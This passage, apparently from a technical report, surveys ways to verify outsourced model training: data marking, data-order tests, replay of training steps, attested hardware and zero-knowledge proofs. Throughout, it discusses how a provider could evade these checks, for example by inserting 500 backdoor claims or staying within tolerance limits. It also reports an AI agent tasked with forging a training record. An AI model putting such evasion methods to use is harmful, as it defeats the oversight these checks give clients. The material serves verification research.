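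A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the explanation that the tester hopes to rule out. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the null hypothesis is true. For vTune, the null hypothesis is that the provider never used the marked examples and simply guessed the signature. Zhang and colleagues make this a generous guess, from a provider who knows which model wrote the signature, what instructions it had and how long the signature is. Such a provider would choose the likeliest signature, which is right with some probability *q*. If the client asks *N* marked questions and requires at least *k* signatures, the p-value is

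P(X ≥ *k*), where X follows a binomial distribution with *N* trials and success probability *q*

Zhang and colleagues marked about 0.5% of the examples in most datasets and set *k* at 10% of *N*. They fine-tuned open models with 2, 7 and 13 billion weights on seven datasets of 7,200 to 87,400 examples, and all the reported p-values were below 10⁻³³. The two smaller models usually produced the signature more than 60% of the time, although one did so only 36% of the time on Japanese news summaries. Marking the data had little effect on the models' performance on their main tasks.

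The binomial formula is valid only if the answers are independent, but all the marked examples share one signature. A provider who guessed it correctly would pass on every question, so the chance of passing by guesswork is *q*. This hardly matters in practice because the client can make *q* tiny. With a signature of twelve random digits, *q* is one in a trillion.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a commercial service by sending OpenAI four fine-tuning jobs, two each for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 1,500 examples per job. The signature appeared every time. This result supports the claim that OpenAI trained these models on the marked examples, which is narrower than their conclusion that OpenAI performs the service "as stated".

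The difference matters if a provider uses only part of the data. Suppose 50 of 10,000 examples carry the mark and the provider trains on a random fifth. That fifth has about a 98% chance of including at least five marked examples, according to the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. In one experiment with the smallest model, five marked examples were enough for the model to learn the signature perfectly, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000, while one or two were not enough. So a provider who skipped 80% of the examples would probably pass the test.

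Requiring more signatures might not help. A random fifth of the data would include about ten of the 50 marked examples, and almost never as many as 25. But all 50 share the same trigger, so a model that has learned it from ten examples will probably respond to it in the other 40. Using several different pairs of triggers and signatures, with a few copies of each, should measure missing data better.

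The insurer could use two pairs to check whether the provider stopped at step 9,000. It would put the first pair in 50 of the claims used in the first 8,000 steps, and the second in 50 of the examples used in the last 1,000. If the provider stops early, the model should learn only the first signature. But the insurer also ordered a lower learning rate from step 8,001, and Souly and colleagues found that altered examples placed at the end of training had little effect when the learning rate fell. The model might therefore fail to learn the second signature even if the provider follows the full schedule. The insurer would have to train a small version of the model on the same schedule to find out how many copies of the second pair it needs.

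Zhang and colleagues warn that a missing signature doesn't prove that the provider skipped the data. They tested several ways a provider might try to cheat and found vTune robust to them, but no set of tests can cover every possible method.

If the provider had shuffled the whole order together, the model would probably have learned both signatures. The marks show that the provider used some data, but not when.

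### Whether training ran to the end

A black-box framework from 2022, for which the client needs only the model's answers, uses an extra task to detect training that stopped too soon. The model can learn this task only after it has more or less finished learning the main one. A hypothesis test sets the score the model has to reach on the extra task.

This relies on a difference between correctly and randomly labelled examples. Learning from one correctly labelled claim helps the model with other claims, because they follow the same rules. Random labels follow no rules, so the model has to memorise each example separately, which it does later in training. In the experiments, models that passed had reached at least 96% of their best performance, and the extra task lowered accuracy by less than 0.25%.

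The framework assumes that the client wants training to continue until the model stops improving. But the insurer ordered a single pass through 2.56 million examples, and an honest run may well end before the model memorises random labels. This kind of test could then reject a provider who did what the insurer asked.

### The order of the data

Language models tend to remember recent training examples better than earlier ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) uses this tendency to detect whether someone has built a product from another developer's model. That developer needs a list of its training examples in the randomly shuffled order used for training.

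The test takes a random sample from this list and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each example. It then compares these probabilities with the examples' positions in the list using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the developer's training run. Because the shuffle was random, an independent model will not systematically assign higher probabilities to later examples, whatever the data contains. The false alarm rate is therefore known exactly. At a threshold of 1%, the test wrongly flags an independent model 1% of the time.

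Some text is easier to predict than other text, which adds noise. Subtracting the predictions of an unrelated model reduces this noise. Doing this cut the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten. The test also works if a service returns only text, because the tester can estimate the probabilities from the service's answers.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. The correlations themselves were usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. For a correlation ρ and *n* examples, the test statistic is

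t = ρ√((*n* − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

which is close to ρ√*n* when ρ is small. If ρ is 0.01, 10,000 examples give t = 1, which chance alone would exceed about 16% of the time. A million examples give t = 10, and the p-value falls to around 10⁻²³.

The test also exposed a probable mistake in a published model. The documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, which researchers often use to study training, describes it as trained on a version of a dataset without duplicates. But the model's predictions matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. Although the developer ran this training itself, a client who outsources training would want to find this kind of error. Kuditipudi and colleagues found it without the developer's logs.

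This test could detect the shuffled run that vTune misses. The insurer would give the provider a seed that fixes the order of the claims in the first 8,000 steps, then compare the delivered model's predictions with that order. If the provider followed the order and the correlation is 0.01, a sample of 100,000 claims gives t = 3.2, which would happen by chance about once in 1,300 tries. If the provider shuffled everything its own way, the correlation should be close to zero.

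A result near zero wouldn't prove that the provider changed the order, because the model may retain too little trace of it. With a correlation of 0.001, even testing all 2,048,000 claims would give a t-statistic of only 1.4. Kuditipudi and colleagues looked for traces of data order from their models' original training, so the insurer would need trial runs to measure how strong the trace is after fine-tuning.

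The insurer also has to test each phase separately, because safety examples come last by design and might be easier to predict for reasons unrelated to order. Kuditipudi and colleagues say the test remains valid within a phase if its data was shuffled. But finding the right order within each phase would not show which phase came first.

### Data that nobody declared

The main weakness of these tests is that extra data barely affects them. Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that a model can show the expected memory of the declared data even if the trainer also used other data. They say that methods of this kind detect added data poorly, including Proof-of-Training-Data, which applies the same memory effect to a provider's checkpoints.

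Suppose the saboteur adds 500 claims to the insurer's data instead of altering existing ones, which makes the run about two steps longer. The model still learns the marked examples, and its predictions still follow the specified order, so it passes both tests with the backdoor in place. Even a p-value of 10⁻⁴⁰, which makes it almost certain that the provider used the marked examples, would not show whether extra claims were added.

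If the insurer suspects the provider of using a particular dataset, it could test for that dataset, provided it can get a copy and knows what to look for. It can't test for claims that the saboteur wrote and never showed to anyone. To rule those out, a verifier has to account for the whole training run, which requires evidence from the training itself.

### The dispute over Solar Open

In January 2026, South Korea had a public argument over whether an AI model had been trained from scratch. The government is funding national AI models, with five teams in the first round and a budget of more than 200 billion won over five years. One team, the company Upstage, released Solar Open 100B on 30 December 2025 and said it had trained the model from scratch. Within two days, Ko Suk-hyun, head of Sionic AI, another AI company, accused Upstage of copying and fine-tuning GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the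 Chinese company Zhipu AI. The government was in a position similar to a client's, since it was paying for a model whose origin mattered.

Ko had compared Solar's and GLM's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a model from becoming too large or too small. He measured the layers' cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. He reported 0.989 and said that independent models should score about 0.38. 동아일보's *위기에 더욱 빛난 ‘업스테이지’, 표절 의혹의 전말과 시사점에 대하여* (2026) gives the fullest account of the argument.

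This comparison was misleading because weights in normalisation layers usually start at 1 and stay near it. For example, the lists (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although their ups and downs are unrelated. Pearson correlation subtracts each list's average first, and for these lists it is exactly 0. Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist at New York University, recommended using Pearson correlation for this comparison, and the result for Solar and GLM was close to zero.

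A control comparison would have exposed the problem. 박 reports in *국가대표 AI 업스테이지 중국 표절” 주장…업스테이지 대표 “전 과정 공개” 반박* that someone applied Ko's method to Phi, an unrelated Microsoft model, and found that it was also more than 90% similar to GLM.

The corrected figure removes Ko's main evidence, but it doesn't prove that Upstage started from scratch. The normalisation layers contain only about 0.0004% of Solar's weights, and Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, used this small share to argue that the rest of the model was different. But Ko had already claimed that Upstage retrained other parts, so differences there wouldn't show that the model was trained from scratch. In 심's *업스테이지 ‘중국 AI 모델 복사’ 주장에 “검증하겠다”*, Lim Sung-bin, a statistician at Korea University, suggested a better comparison, which would examine the spread of the weights, the absolute differences between them, and whether the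 outliers occur in the same places.

Upstage answered at a public session on 2 January by showing checkpoints and detailed training logs, which companies normally keep private. The error started high and fell as the model processed more text, as expected with random starting weights. A copied model would normally start with a lower error or improve much faster, although replacing some of its parts could hide this at first.

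The logs were evidence of where the training had started, which was the actual question. ZDNet Korea's *뿔난 업스테이지, '솔라 오픈 100B' 中 모델 파생 의혹에 공개 검증 '맞불'* had noted before the session that Ko's analysis covered only the published weights, not the data, logs or code. But Upstage had produced the logs and chose how to present them. Showing a curve on a screen doesn't prove that it came from training the released model. Checkpoints can link the curve to the model if outsiders can examine them and recompute some of the training between them.

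Upstage stayed in the programme and released its second-round model in July (안, 2026, *업스테이지, 독파모 2차 '솔라 오픈2' 공개…"GPU 2장으로 실무형 AI 구현*). This suggests that the accusation did not persuade the government.

The insurer could make better use of the weights than Ko did, because it knows which starting model it ordered. Fine-tuning usually changes most weights only slightly, so if the provider began with an earlier release of the same open model, the delivered weights should be closer to that release than to the specified one. The insurer can download both releases and compare every weight with the delivered model's, which takes far less computing than the training did.

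## Checking a training run by repeating parts of it

Comparing the delivered weights with two releases can show the insurer where the run started, but not what the provider did in the next 10,000 steps. To find that out, a verifier needs a training record, meaning the checkpoints, batches, settings and random seeds that the provider keeps so that someone can examine the run later. The verifier can then check the record by repeating some of the steps, which is called replay.

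### The procedure

A replay check has five stages:

1. Before training, the client and the provider agree on the starting model, the data and their order, the random seeds, the settings and the code.
2. During training, the provider saves checkpoints at agreed steps. Many optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, and the checkpoint has to include these because the next update depends on them.
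3. The provider publishes a commitment to each checkpoint, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the file. Changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint, so the provider can't swap the checkpoint later without anyone noticing.
4. Once the provider has committed to the whole run, the verifier picks some steps at random.
5. The provider hands over the checkpoints before and after each chosen step. The verifier checks them against the commitments, repeats the step with the specified batch and compares the results.

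A provider who knew before committing which steps the verifier would repeat could do only those steps properly. *Trusting What You Cannot See* therefore recommends choosing the steps after training has ended, because checks made during training gradually reveal what the client tends to examine. However, a client who checks early can stop a faulty run before paying for the rest of it.

The check works even though the provider computed the fingerprints, because the checkpoints form a chain. In OVIG, the system that Su and colleagues built for outsourced fine-tuning, the first checkpoint must match the specified starting model and the last must match the delivered one. Each stretch of training begins at the checkpoint where the previous stretch ended. If the specification couldn't have produced the delivered model, at least one stretch doesn't follow from its starting point, and the verifier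 has to find that stretch.

### How many steps to repeat

Suppose the insurer replays 300 of the 10,000 steps in its run, or 3%. If the provider altered 1% of the steps, the sampling formula gives a 95% chance of replaying at least one of them. If the provider altered only one step, the chance is 3%. The fully shuffled run fails at the first step the insurer replays, because every batch in that run has the wrong mix.

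The chance that replay finds the 500 sabotaged claims depends on how they are distributed. If they were scattered at random over the 8,000 steps that train on claims, they would affect about 485 steps, and 300 replays would almost certainly include one of those. If they were all in two batches, the chance would be only 6%. But the insurer supplied the claims, so a program can compare every batch the provider declares with the original. Replay is then needed only to catch a provider who declared the right batches but trained on others.

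Replaying a step requires the model's state just before it, and saving that state for all 10,000 steps would take a lot of storage. The provider could instead save a checkpoint every 100 steps, and the insurer could replay three of the 100 stretches between checkpoints. This covers 300 steps, so if the altered steps are scattered at random, the chance of finding one is still about 95%. But a fault that lasts for 100 steps in a row affects only one or two stretches, so three replays find it only 3% to 6% of the time. Many ordinary faults, such as a wrong setting after a restart, would probably last for many steps.

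The verifier can also start from the last saved state and work forward to the chosen step. Liu and Sharma calculate what this costs. Let *r* be the number of saves per training step, γ the cost of a save, ε the cost of repeating a step and *p* the share of steps the verifier checks. With evenly spaced saves, a chosen step comes on average (1/*r* − 1)/2 steps after the last one, so the extra cost per training step is

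γ*r* + ½ε*p*(1/*r* − 1)

This is lowest when *r* is about √(ε*p*/2γ). If a save takes as many resources as repeating one step, and the verifier checks 1% of the steps, it is best to save every 14 steps.

### Why honest results differ

Two honest runs can produce exactly the same results on identical machines, as they did on the healthy machines in Ma and colleagues' experiments. Comparing results is harder when the runs use different types of graphics processor, because rounding usually makes the results differ even with every available setting for repeatable results switched on.

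*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* attributes these differences to how each type of processor organises its work. A graphics processor splits a large multiplication into thousands of small parallel tasks. Processor types have different numbers and sizes of computing units, so they split the work differently and add the partial results in a different order. They also fetch data from memory at different speeds, which affects which task finishes first.

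A verifier can respond in three ways: copy the provider's rounding, allow for small differences, or repeat the steps on the provider's own machine.

### Copying the provider's rounding

In the method from *Optimistic Verifiable Training*, the program calculates with more digits than the finished model needs, then rounds each intermediate result to the precision the client ordered. Most differences between processors are in the extra digits, so rounding removes them.

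Rounding doesn't remove all of the differences between processors. For example, when rounding to whole numbers, if the provider's processor gets 2.4999 and the auditor's gets 2.5001, the provider rounds to 2 and the auditor to 3. The provider therefore logs which way it rounded such borderline values, and the auditor rounds the same way. Copying the direction would create a mismatch for values close to a whole number. If the provider gets 3.0001 and the auditor 2.9999, both should round to 3, but an auditor who copied "down" would get 2. So the provider logs the direction only when the value is far enough from the number it rounds to.

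With this method, the auditor got exactly the same weights as the provider on three types of Nvidia processor. The models were ResNet-50, which recognises images and has 23 million weights, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million.

Exact agreement lets the two sides settle a dispute with very little computing. Each side combines the fingerprints of its checkpoints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single fingerprint covers the whole run. This structure is called a Merkle tree. If the two final fingerprints match, the runs were identical. If they differ, the auditor compares the fingerprints one level down, follows the branch containing the first difference, and repeats this until it reaches two neighbouring checkpoints, one that matches and one that doesn't. With a checkpoint after each of the insurer's 10,000 steps, this takes about 14 rounds. A judge then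 recomputes only the step between those two checkpoints to see who is right. This protects an honest provider from a false accusation as well as the client from a bad model.

The scheme is "optimistic" because the client accepts the model unless someone challenges it. An auditor who does challenge it has to repeat the entire run, but will find even a single altered step, which sampling would usually miss. Su and colleagues estimate that when a job trains only a small part of a model, the scheme's rounding logs need about 1,149 times as much storage as OVIG's records, because the logs have to cover calculations in the whole model. This is one research team's estimate of a competing method, but the reason for the difference is sound.

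### Early schemes that allowed for differences

In Proof-of-Learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer keeps checkpoints and a list of the batches. The verifier repeats selected updates and accepts them if the resulting weights are close enough to the recorded ones. Other researchers soon forged training records that passed the early versions, according to *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025).

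Proof-of-Training-Data followed in 2023 and added a test of whether each checkpoint has memorized the batches that the model was supposedly just trained on. *Optimistic Verifiable Training* notes that this method resists several of the known forgeries, but works only for supervised learning, where each example comes with a correct answer, and only if models memorize recent data better.

Chang and colleagues designed their own scheme for a different kind of dispute, in which two parties claim to have trained the same model and a court or patent office has to decide which of them did. The verifier never sees the training data. It takes a stretch of each party's checkpoints and searches for artificial data that would move the model along the same path. It then trains three new models on the artificial data and tests them on real examples. Chang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions,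 genuine checkpoints depend more closely on the training data than checkpoints forged with little effort do. Artificial data recovered from genuine checkpoints should therefore train better models.

This method was tested on three small image-recognition networks and seven forged records. It always identified the genuine record when the artificial dataset was the largest size tested, but a smaller dataset could change the result.

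The scheme would appeal to a client whose data is confidential, but it ranks rival records against each other, and the insurer has only one. If the provider did train the model but secretly included 500 altered claims, the artificial data would probably be about as good as data from an honest run.

### Comparing gradients

Su and colleagues also allow for small differences, but they compare gradients instead of weights. The program may scale down or cap a gradient before using it to update the weights, which can hide a deviation from a verifier that looks only at the weights. In OVIG, the verifier repeats a stretch of training to get its own final weights. It then computes the gradient twice on the same batch, once with its own weights and once with the provider's.

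A gradient for a large model contains millions of numbers, and very different errors in them can give the same overall distance. If a million numbers are each off by 0.001, the usual distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences) is 1. If one number is off by 1 and the rest are correct, the distance is also 1. OVIG therefore sorts the differences by size and sets a separate limit at each of many points in the ranking, such as the 10th percentile, the median and the largest. The largest difference is 0.001 in the first case and 1 in the second, so a suitable limit on it would separate them.

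The limits come from honest runs. Before the job starts, someone trains the model briefly, replays the steps on several types of processor, and records the largest differences. Su and colleagues used ten types, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, and in most tests tripled the limits as a safety margin. Differences between honest runs are larger early in training, so limits based on the first few steps are looser than necessary for the rest of the run.

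They then tested four ways a provider might depart from the specification: dropping a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating at lower precision and slightly changing the input. For each model and each spacing of checkpoints, they altered 200 of 1,000 stretches. The check caught all 200 and rejected none of the unaltered ones. The differences in the altered stretches were typically hundreds to millions of times the limit.

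A provider who knows the limits might try to stay just inside them. In the tests, changes within the limits were too small to alter any of the 100 targeted answers, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints. Proof-of-Learning's measure, the distance between weights, allowed changes that altered all 100 in the language model Qwen3-4B. The test runs were fairly short, so they don't rule out small permitted changes adding up over a million steps.

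False alarms also matter, because a verifier checks many stretches and the provider fails if any one is rejected. Su and colleagues tried reusing limits for different data, layers, text lengths and processors. On average, 0.055% of honest stretches failed, but the rate was 1.1% for stretches from a general instruction dataset when the limits had been set using mathematics problems. If failures were independent, an honest provider facing 25 checks at that higher rate would fail at least one about 24% of the time. The insurer should therefore set the limits using its own claims data.

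The headline estimate is that auditing increases computing by 14.3%. This figure comes from a model of a million-step run with a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, in which a five-member committee replays 25 of the 500 stretches between checkpoints. If the provider altered five stretches, this audit would have only about a 23% chance of including one of them. A 95% chance would require replaying about 45% of the run. OVIG is designed to work with the lower odds because a provider who is caught loses a deposit.

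### Replaying a few layers at a time

Some clients can't replay any of the training themselves because the provider won't release the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* describes AFTUNE, a March 2026 system designed for these clients. The replay happens on the provider's premises, inside a secure enclave, which is a sealed area of a processor that the provider can't tamper with if the hardware works as intended. The client learns only whether the check passed.

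A large language model is too big for an enclave, so AFTUNE divides the training run into blocks. The model consists of layers, each of which passes its output to the next. A block covers one group of layers during one group of steps, for example four layers during eight steps. The provider records each block's inputs and outputs, and the enclave can check any block without loading the others. The output of one block has to match the input of the next, so the blocks are linked like the checkpoints in OVIG's chain.

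A check can detect wrong training data only in the first group of layers, where the data enters, because the later groups still process it correctly. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, or eight groups of four, so only one block in eight would show that the provider had shuffled the data. The insurer would need to check 23 random blocks for a 95% chance of noticing, but only one if it chose a block from the first group.

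*Trusting What You Cannot See* calculates the same effect for a run in which 10% of the examples are malicious. Checking 20% of all blocks finds the problem 36% of the time, while checking 10% of the input blocks finds it 98% of the time. Tampering with the weights is harder to find. If the provider changes a tenth of the weights at one step, the change can fit inside a single block, so a client who checks half of all blocks has a 50% chance of catching it.

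The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. Recording slowed training by 18% to 36% for Llama and 11% to 28% for Qwen, depending on the size of the blocks. Larger blocks slow training less, but rounding differences build up over the longer calculation. Checking one block took between 21 seconds and about two minutes.

Storage could be a bigger obstacle. The most efficient Llama configuration produced 131 gigabytes of records for 2,048 examples. At that rate, the insurer's 2.56 million examples would produce about 164 terabytes. Saving fewer checkpoints would reduce the total, but the record would still include the data passed between groups of layers at every step.

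### Repeating steps during the run

Witnesses, the system Liu and Sharma published in September 2026, repeats training steps on the provider's own machine moments after the provider runs them. It therefore doesn't have to store thousands of checkpoints or allow for differences between types of processor.

At every step, a checking program records fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser's state and the batch. It uses these records to randomly select about 1% of the steps. For each selected step, the program recovers the earlier state, repeats the update and compares the results. The provider has to commit to a step before the selection, so it can't know in advance which steps will be checked. The program signs each record and links it to the previous one. The verifier later reads this chain of records without repeating the training or seeing the data.

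Taking a fingerprint of billions of weights at every step has to be fast. Witnesses does this by multiplying each table of weights by a fixed, much narrower table of random numbers. In a simplified example, the program records only the sum of a row of three weights. Changing just one weight would change the sum, so a change that leaves the sum the same must involve at least two. If the program records several different weighted sums of the row, a change that leaves them all the same must involve even more weights. On selected steps the program also compares one randomly chosen weight exactly, which is more likely to catch a change that involves many weights.

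The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the test results. A language model has so many weights that a change confined to one row could satisfy the theory and still almost certainly miss the weight selected for exact comparison. In the experiments, however, the researchers tried to change a model's behaviour without changing its fingerprint, and they couldn't do so meaningfully without damaging the model.

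Witnesses also detected data that the provider had removed, replaced or added (which memory-based tests tend to miss), at rates close to those the sampling formula predicts. Checking 1% of steps would give about a 92% chance of catching at least one of 250 altered documents if each were in a different step. If all 250 were in one step, the chance would be 1%.

The record also lets someone who has a particular text check whether the provider trained on it, without seeing the rest of the data. The insurer could use this to confirm that the provider kept the test claims out of training.

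Training a model with 2.02 billion weights on two processors took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Liu and Sharma call Witnesses the first system of its kind to handle models with billions of weights with practical overheads. AFTUNE had already handled larger models, but in fine-tuning, whereas Liu and Sharma trained theirs from scratch.

The main doubt is whether the checking program can be trusted, because it runs on a machine that the provider controls. Its code is deliberately scrambled, and the verifier has to assume that the provider can't alter or imitate it. A provider who could do so might sign a perfect record of a run that never took place. Liu and Sharma gave the program to an AI coding agent and told it to forge a record that would pass. The agent failed after eight hours, but they acknowledge that this wasn't a full professional security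 audit. A provider with a valuable contract could spend far longer trying. Their formal argument instead assumes a cryptographic proof that the checking program ran correctly, which would be safer but slower.

### The systems side by side

| System | Largest model tested | Extra cost | Errors reported | Who sees the training data | What the client must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Optimistic Verifiable Training* | GPT-2, 117 million weights | The auditor repeats the whole run | Exact agreement in all tests | The auditor | An auditor, or a judge who recomputes the disputed step |
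| Chang and colleagues | ResNet-34, on small images | The verifier creates artificial data and trains three models | Genuine record ranked first with the largest artificial datasets | Nobody but the trainer | A verifier with suitable test data |
| AFTUNE (*Trusting What You Cannot See*) | Qwen3-14B | 11–36% more training time for the language models | Misses depend on the blocks chosen, false alarms judged unlikely | The provider and its enclave | The secure processor |
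| OVIG (Su and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B, training up to about 1 billion of its weights | 14.3% more computing in a modelled run | No misses in the stretches checked, false alarms up to 1.1% with reused limits | The whole committee | A majority of the committee |
| Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | 2.02 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Misses close to the sampling formula, honest runs pass | Nobody but the trainer | The scrambled checking program |

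The overhead figures are not directly comparable. Those for AFTUNE and Witnesses cover the provider's overhead during training, and AFTUNE's figure excludes the later checks. OVIG's figure includes the committee's replays but excludes setting the limits.

### Confidential data and weights

An insurer that does the replay itself sees only its own claims, but a third party hired to do it would need access to them too. Su and colleagues make the dataset available to the entire committee and leave privacy for future work, so most insurers could not use OVIG as it stands.

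The provider may also want to keep its data or model private. A client whose Nova recipe mixes in Amazon's proprietary data can't replay those batches, because it doesn't receive the examples. An enclave like AFTUNE's could replay them, but someone would still have to decide whether the hidden examples belonged to the category the client ordered. Witnesses hides the data from the verifier, but the verifier needs the starting model and the finished weights, so it doesn't suit a model that the client can use only through the provider's service.

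### Training data that the run produces

The tests above used datasets that existed before training began. In the insurer's RL phase, the model produces the data by processing simulated claims, so a verifier has to account for the model's attempts, the simulated claims system's responses, the grader's scores and the update to the weights.

The update is the easiest of these to check. If the provider commits to the attempts and the scores, the verifier can treat them as an ordinary batch and replay the update. But this doesn't show that the attempts came from the right model or the scores from the right grader.

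Repeating the attempts is harder, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Suppose it writes "approve" whenever a random number is below the probability it assigns to that word. If the random number is 0.62000, and the probability comes out as 0.62001 on one processor and 0.61999 on another, the model approves the claim only on the first. Everything it does afterwards may be different, so allowing for small numerical differences doesn't help. The verifier could instead give the recorded words back to the model one at a time and check that each was a possible choice, with a little leeway when the random number is this close to the probability.

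AFTUNE already does something similar for a finished model. It records the calculations behind an answer and repeats some of them in the enclave. *Trusting What You Cannot See* found that this check requires 32-bit numbers, because rounding errors in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, were sometimes about as large as deliberate changes that altered the answer.

The environment may be impossible to repeat if it depends on the time of day, a live website or another company's model. Liu and Sharma's public website for verified runs has a similar limitation. It can record the inputs and outputs of an evaluation that uses an environment, but it doesn't verify the scoring.

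A perfectly repeatable environment may still be the wrong one. If the simulated claims system applies last year's policy rules, replaying an attempt in it gives the same wrong score, and the provider passes the check. The verifier must first check that the software is the version the client approved. A fingerprint makes this possible, but only if the client had a correct version to take it from.

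### Larger and longer runs

Liu and Sharma measured the overhead of their largest run using 100 million tokens. Even SmolLM3, a small model, was trained on 110,000 times as many. Some of the evidence on scaling is encouraging. The relative overhead of AFTUNE was lower for the 14-billion-weight model than for the 8-billion-weight one, and the overhead of Witnesses rose steadily between 100 million and 2 billion weights.

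The storage figures for OVIG are harder to apply to runs that train every weight. Su and colleagues reduced the records of their modelled run from about 100 terabytes to 50 gigabytes by saving only every 2,000 steps, but that run trained only 25 million of the model's 4 billion weights. If it had trained all of them, the records would take up about 8 terabytes at the same interval, or about 24 with an optimiser that stores two more numbers for each weight.

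Long runs also crash, and providers replace broken machines partway through. Witnesses counts an abandoned run as a failure, because a provider could otherwise keep restarting until the random draws missed its alterations. An honest provider therefore needs a reliable way to continue the same record after a crash. The website can save its progress if the connection drops, but the published tests don't include a run of several weeks on thousands of processors, so they can't show how often a frontier run would lose its record or raise a false alarm.

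The insurer's fine-tuning job is much closer to what researchers have tested. If the insurer ordered a version of an open model with a few billion weights, it could have the provider commit to regular checkpoints, then rent the same type of processor from another company and repeat some of the training between checkpoints. With the same software and settings for repeatable results, the repeated training might match the original exactly. If it didn't, the insurer would need limits like OVIG's to judge whether the difference was more than rounding.

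## Cryptographic proofs and attested hardware

The insurer can replay parts of its run because it has the data, the finished weights and access to similar processors. Many clients lack at least one of these. Two other methods let a client check a run without repeating any of it. The provider can supply a mathematical proof that it followed the specification, but producing the proof takes a lot of computation. It can instead train on a machine with a protected chip that signs a statement of which code and data the machine loaded. This adds little computation, but the client has to trust the chip.

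### What a proof of training covers

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Peng and colleagues review 27 studies, published between June 2017 and August 2025, that apply such proofs to machine learning. Some of the proofs show how a model was trained, while others show that it got a particular test score or produced a particular answer.

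To prove a training run, the provider first publishes the update rule and commitments (cryptographic fingerprints) to the starting model and the data. For each step, it then proves that some batch from the committed dataset, under the agreed rule, turns the model with fingerprint A into the model with fingerprint B. The verifier sees the two fingerprints, the rule and the proof, while the batch, gradients and weights can stay private. The next step has to start from the model with fingerprint B, so the steps form a chain. The provider can also combine two proofs into one by proving that both are valid. Repeating this leaves a single short proof for the whole run.

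The verifier needs no data and very little computing power. If the provider proves every step, the verifier also avoids the risk that a sample misses an altered one. The insurer has less need for secrecy because it supplied the claims itself, but an outside auditor could check the run without seeing any customer's records.

### Why proving costs more than training

Proof systems work with equations between whole numbers. The provider's program must translate the training calculations into such equations, called constraints, and then do cryptographic work on them that takes far longer than the original arithmetic. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimate that representing one multiplication and addition as a graphics processor performs them takes about 90 constraints. They cite an earlier estimate that existing methods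 would impose an overhead of about 500,000-fold on a frontier training run.

There is a shortcut for the most common calculation, multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the provider claims that table A times table B gives table C, and each has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Computing C takes a billion multiplications. A verifier can instead pick a random list of numbers *r* and check whether

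A × (B × *r*) = C × *r*

This takes about three million multiplications, and if C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ.

But the shortcut requires exact arithmetic. Graphics processors round their results, and the two sides of the equation round differently, so the check would reject honest work. Most systems therefore convert the model's numbers to whole numbers on a fixed scale (3.14159 becomes 3,142 on a scale of 1,000) and prove the calculation in that form, which differs slightly from what a graphics processor would normally compute. Some functions, such as the one that turns a model's scores into probabilities, don't reduce to additions and multiplications, so the systems approximate them or use lookup tables.

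The two papers report these costs for earlier systems:

| System | What it proves | Model size (weights) | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | One answer | 81 million | About an hour |
| zkLLM | One answer calculation | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes |
| zkDL | The calculations for one training update | 10 million | Tens of seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA fine-tuning step | 13 billion | About 250 seconds |

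VeriLoRA comes closest to what the insurer needs, but published descriptions differ on whether its proving time is per training step or per example. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give 250 seconds for one step on a single small batch, while Peng and colleagues give "below 600 seconds per sample". At 250 seconds per step, proving the insurer's 10,000 steps would take 29 days on one processor. At 250 seconds per example, proving all 2.56 million examples would take 20 years. Using more processors would shorten the wait but not reduce the total work. Checking a proof takes less than four seconds.

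### Fine-tuning under a declared policy

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system, VFT, that also covers the choice of data. Before training, the provider publishes fingerprints of the starting model, the dataset and a policy document. The policy lists the permitted sources and licences, the rule for choosing batches, the optimiser's settings, the learning-rate schedule and a limit for each category of data. The dataset's fingerprint covers each example with its source, licence and category, so the provider can't relabel an example later.

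VFT can choose batches by public or private sampling. In public sampling, a shared seed and the step number determine the batch, so anyone with the seed can work out which examples belong in it. In private sampling, the choice stays hidden, and the provider proves only that every example came from the committed dataset. Private sampling made proving about 6% slower.

The limits apply to each epoch. If *n* is the number of examples from one category in a given step, and γ is that category's limit, the provider has to prove that

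sum of *n* over all steps in the epoch ≤ γ

for every category. The proof for each step also covers the optimiser's calculation and the learning rate. When Akgül and colleagues deliberately raised the learning rate or changed an optimiser setting partway through, the proof failed immediately.

VFT is practical only for methods like LoRA, which freeze most of the model. With texts of 2,048 tokens, proving one step took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16 on a server with several graphics processors. Doubling the length of the texts raised the rank-8 time to 40 seconds. A laptop checked the final proof, which was about 4 megabytes, in 0.2 seconds. The whole-number arithmetic also raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) by 2–3%.

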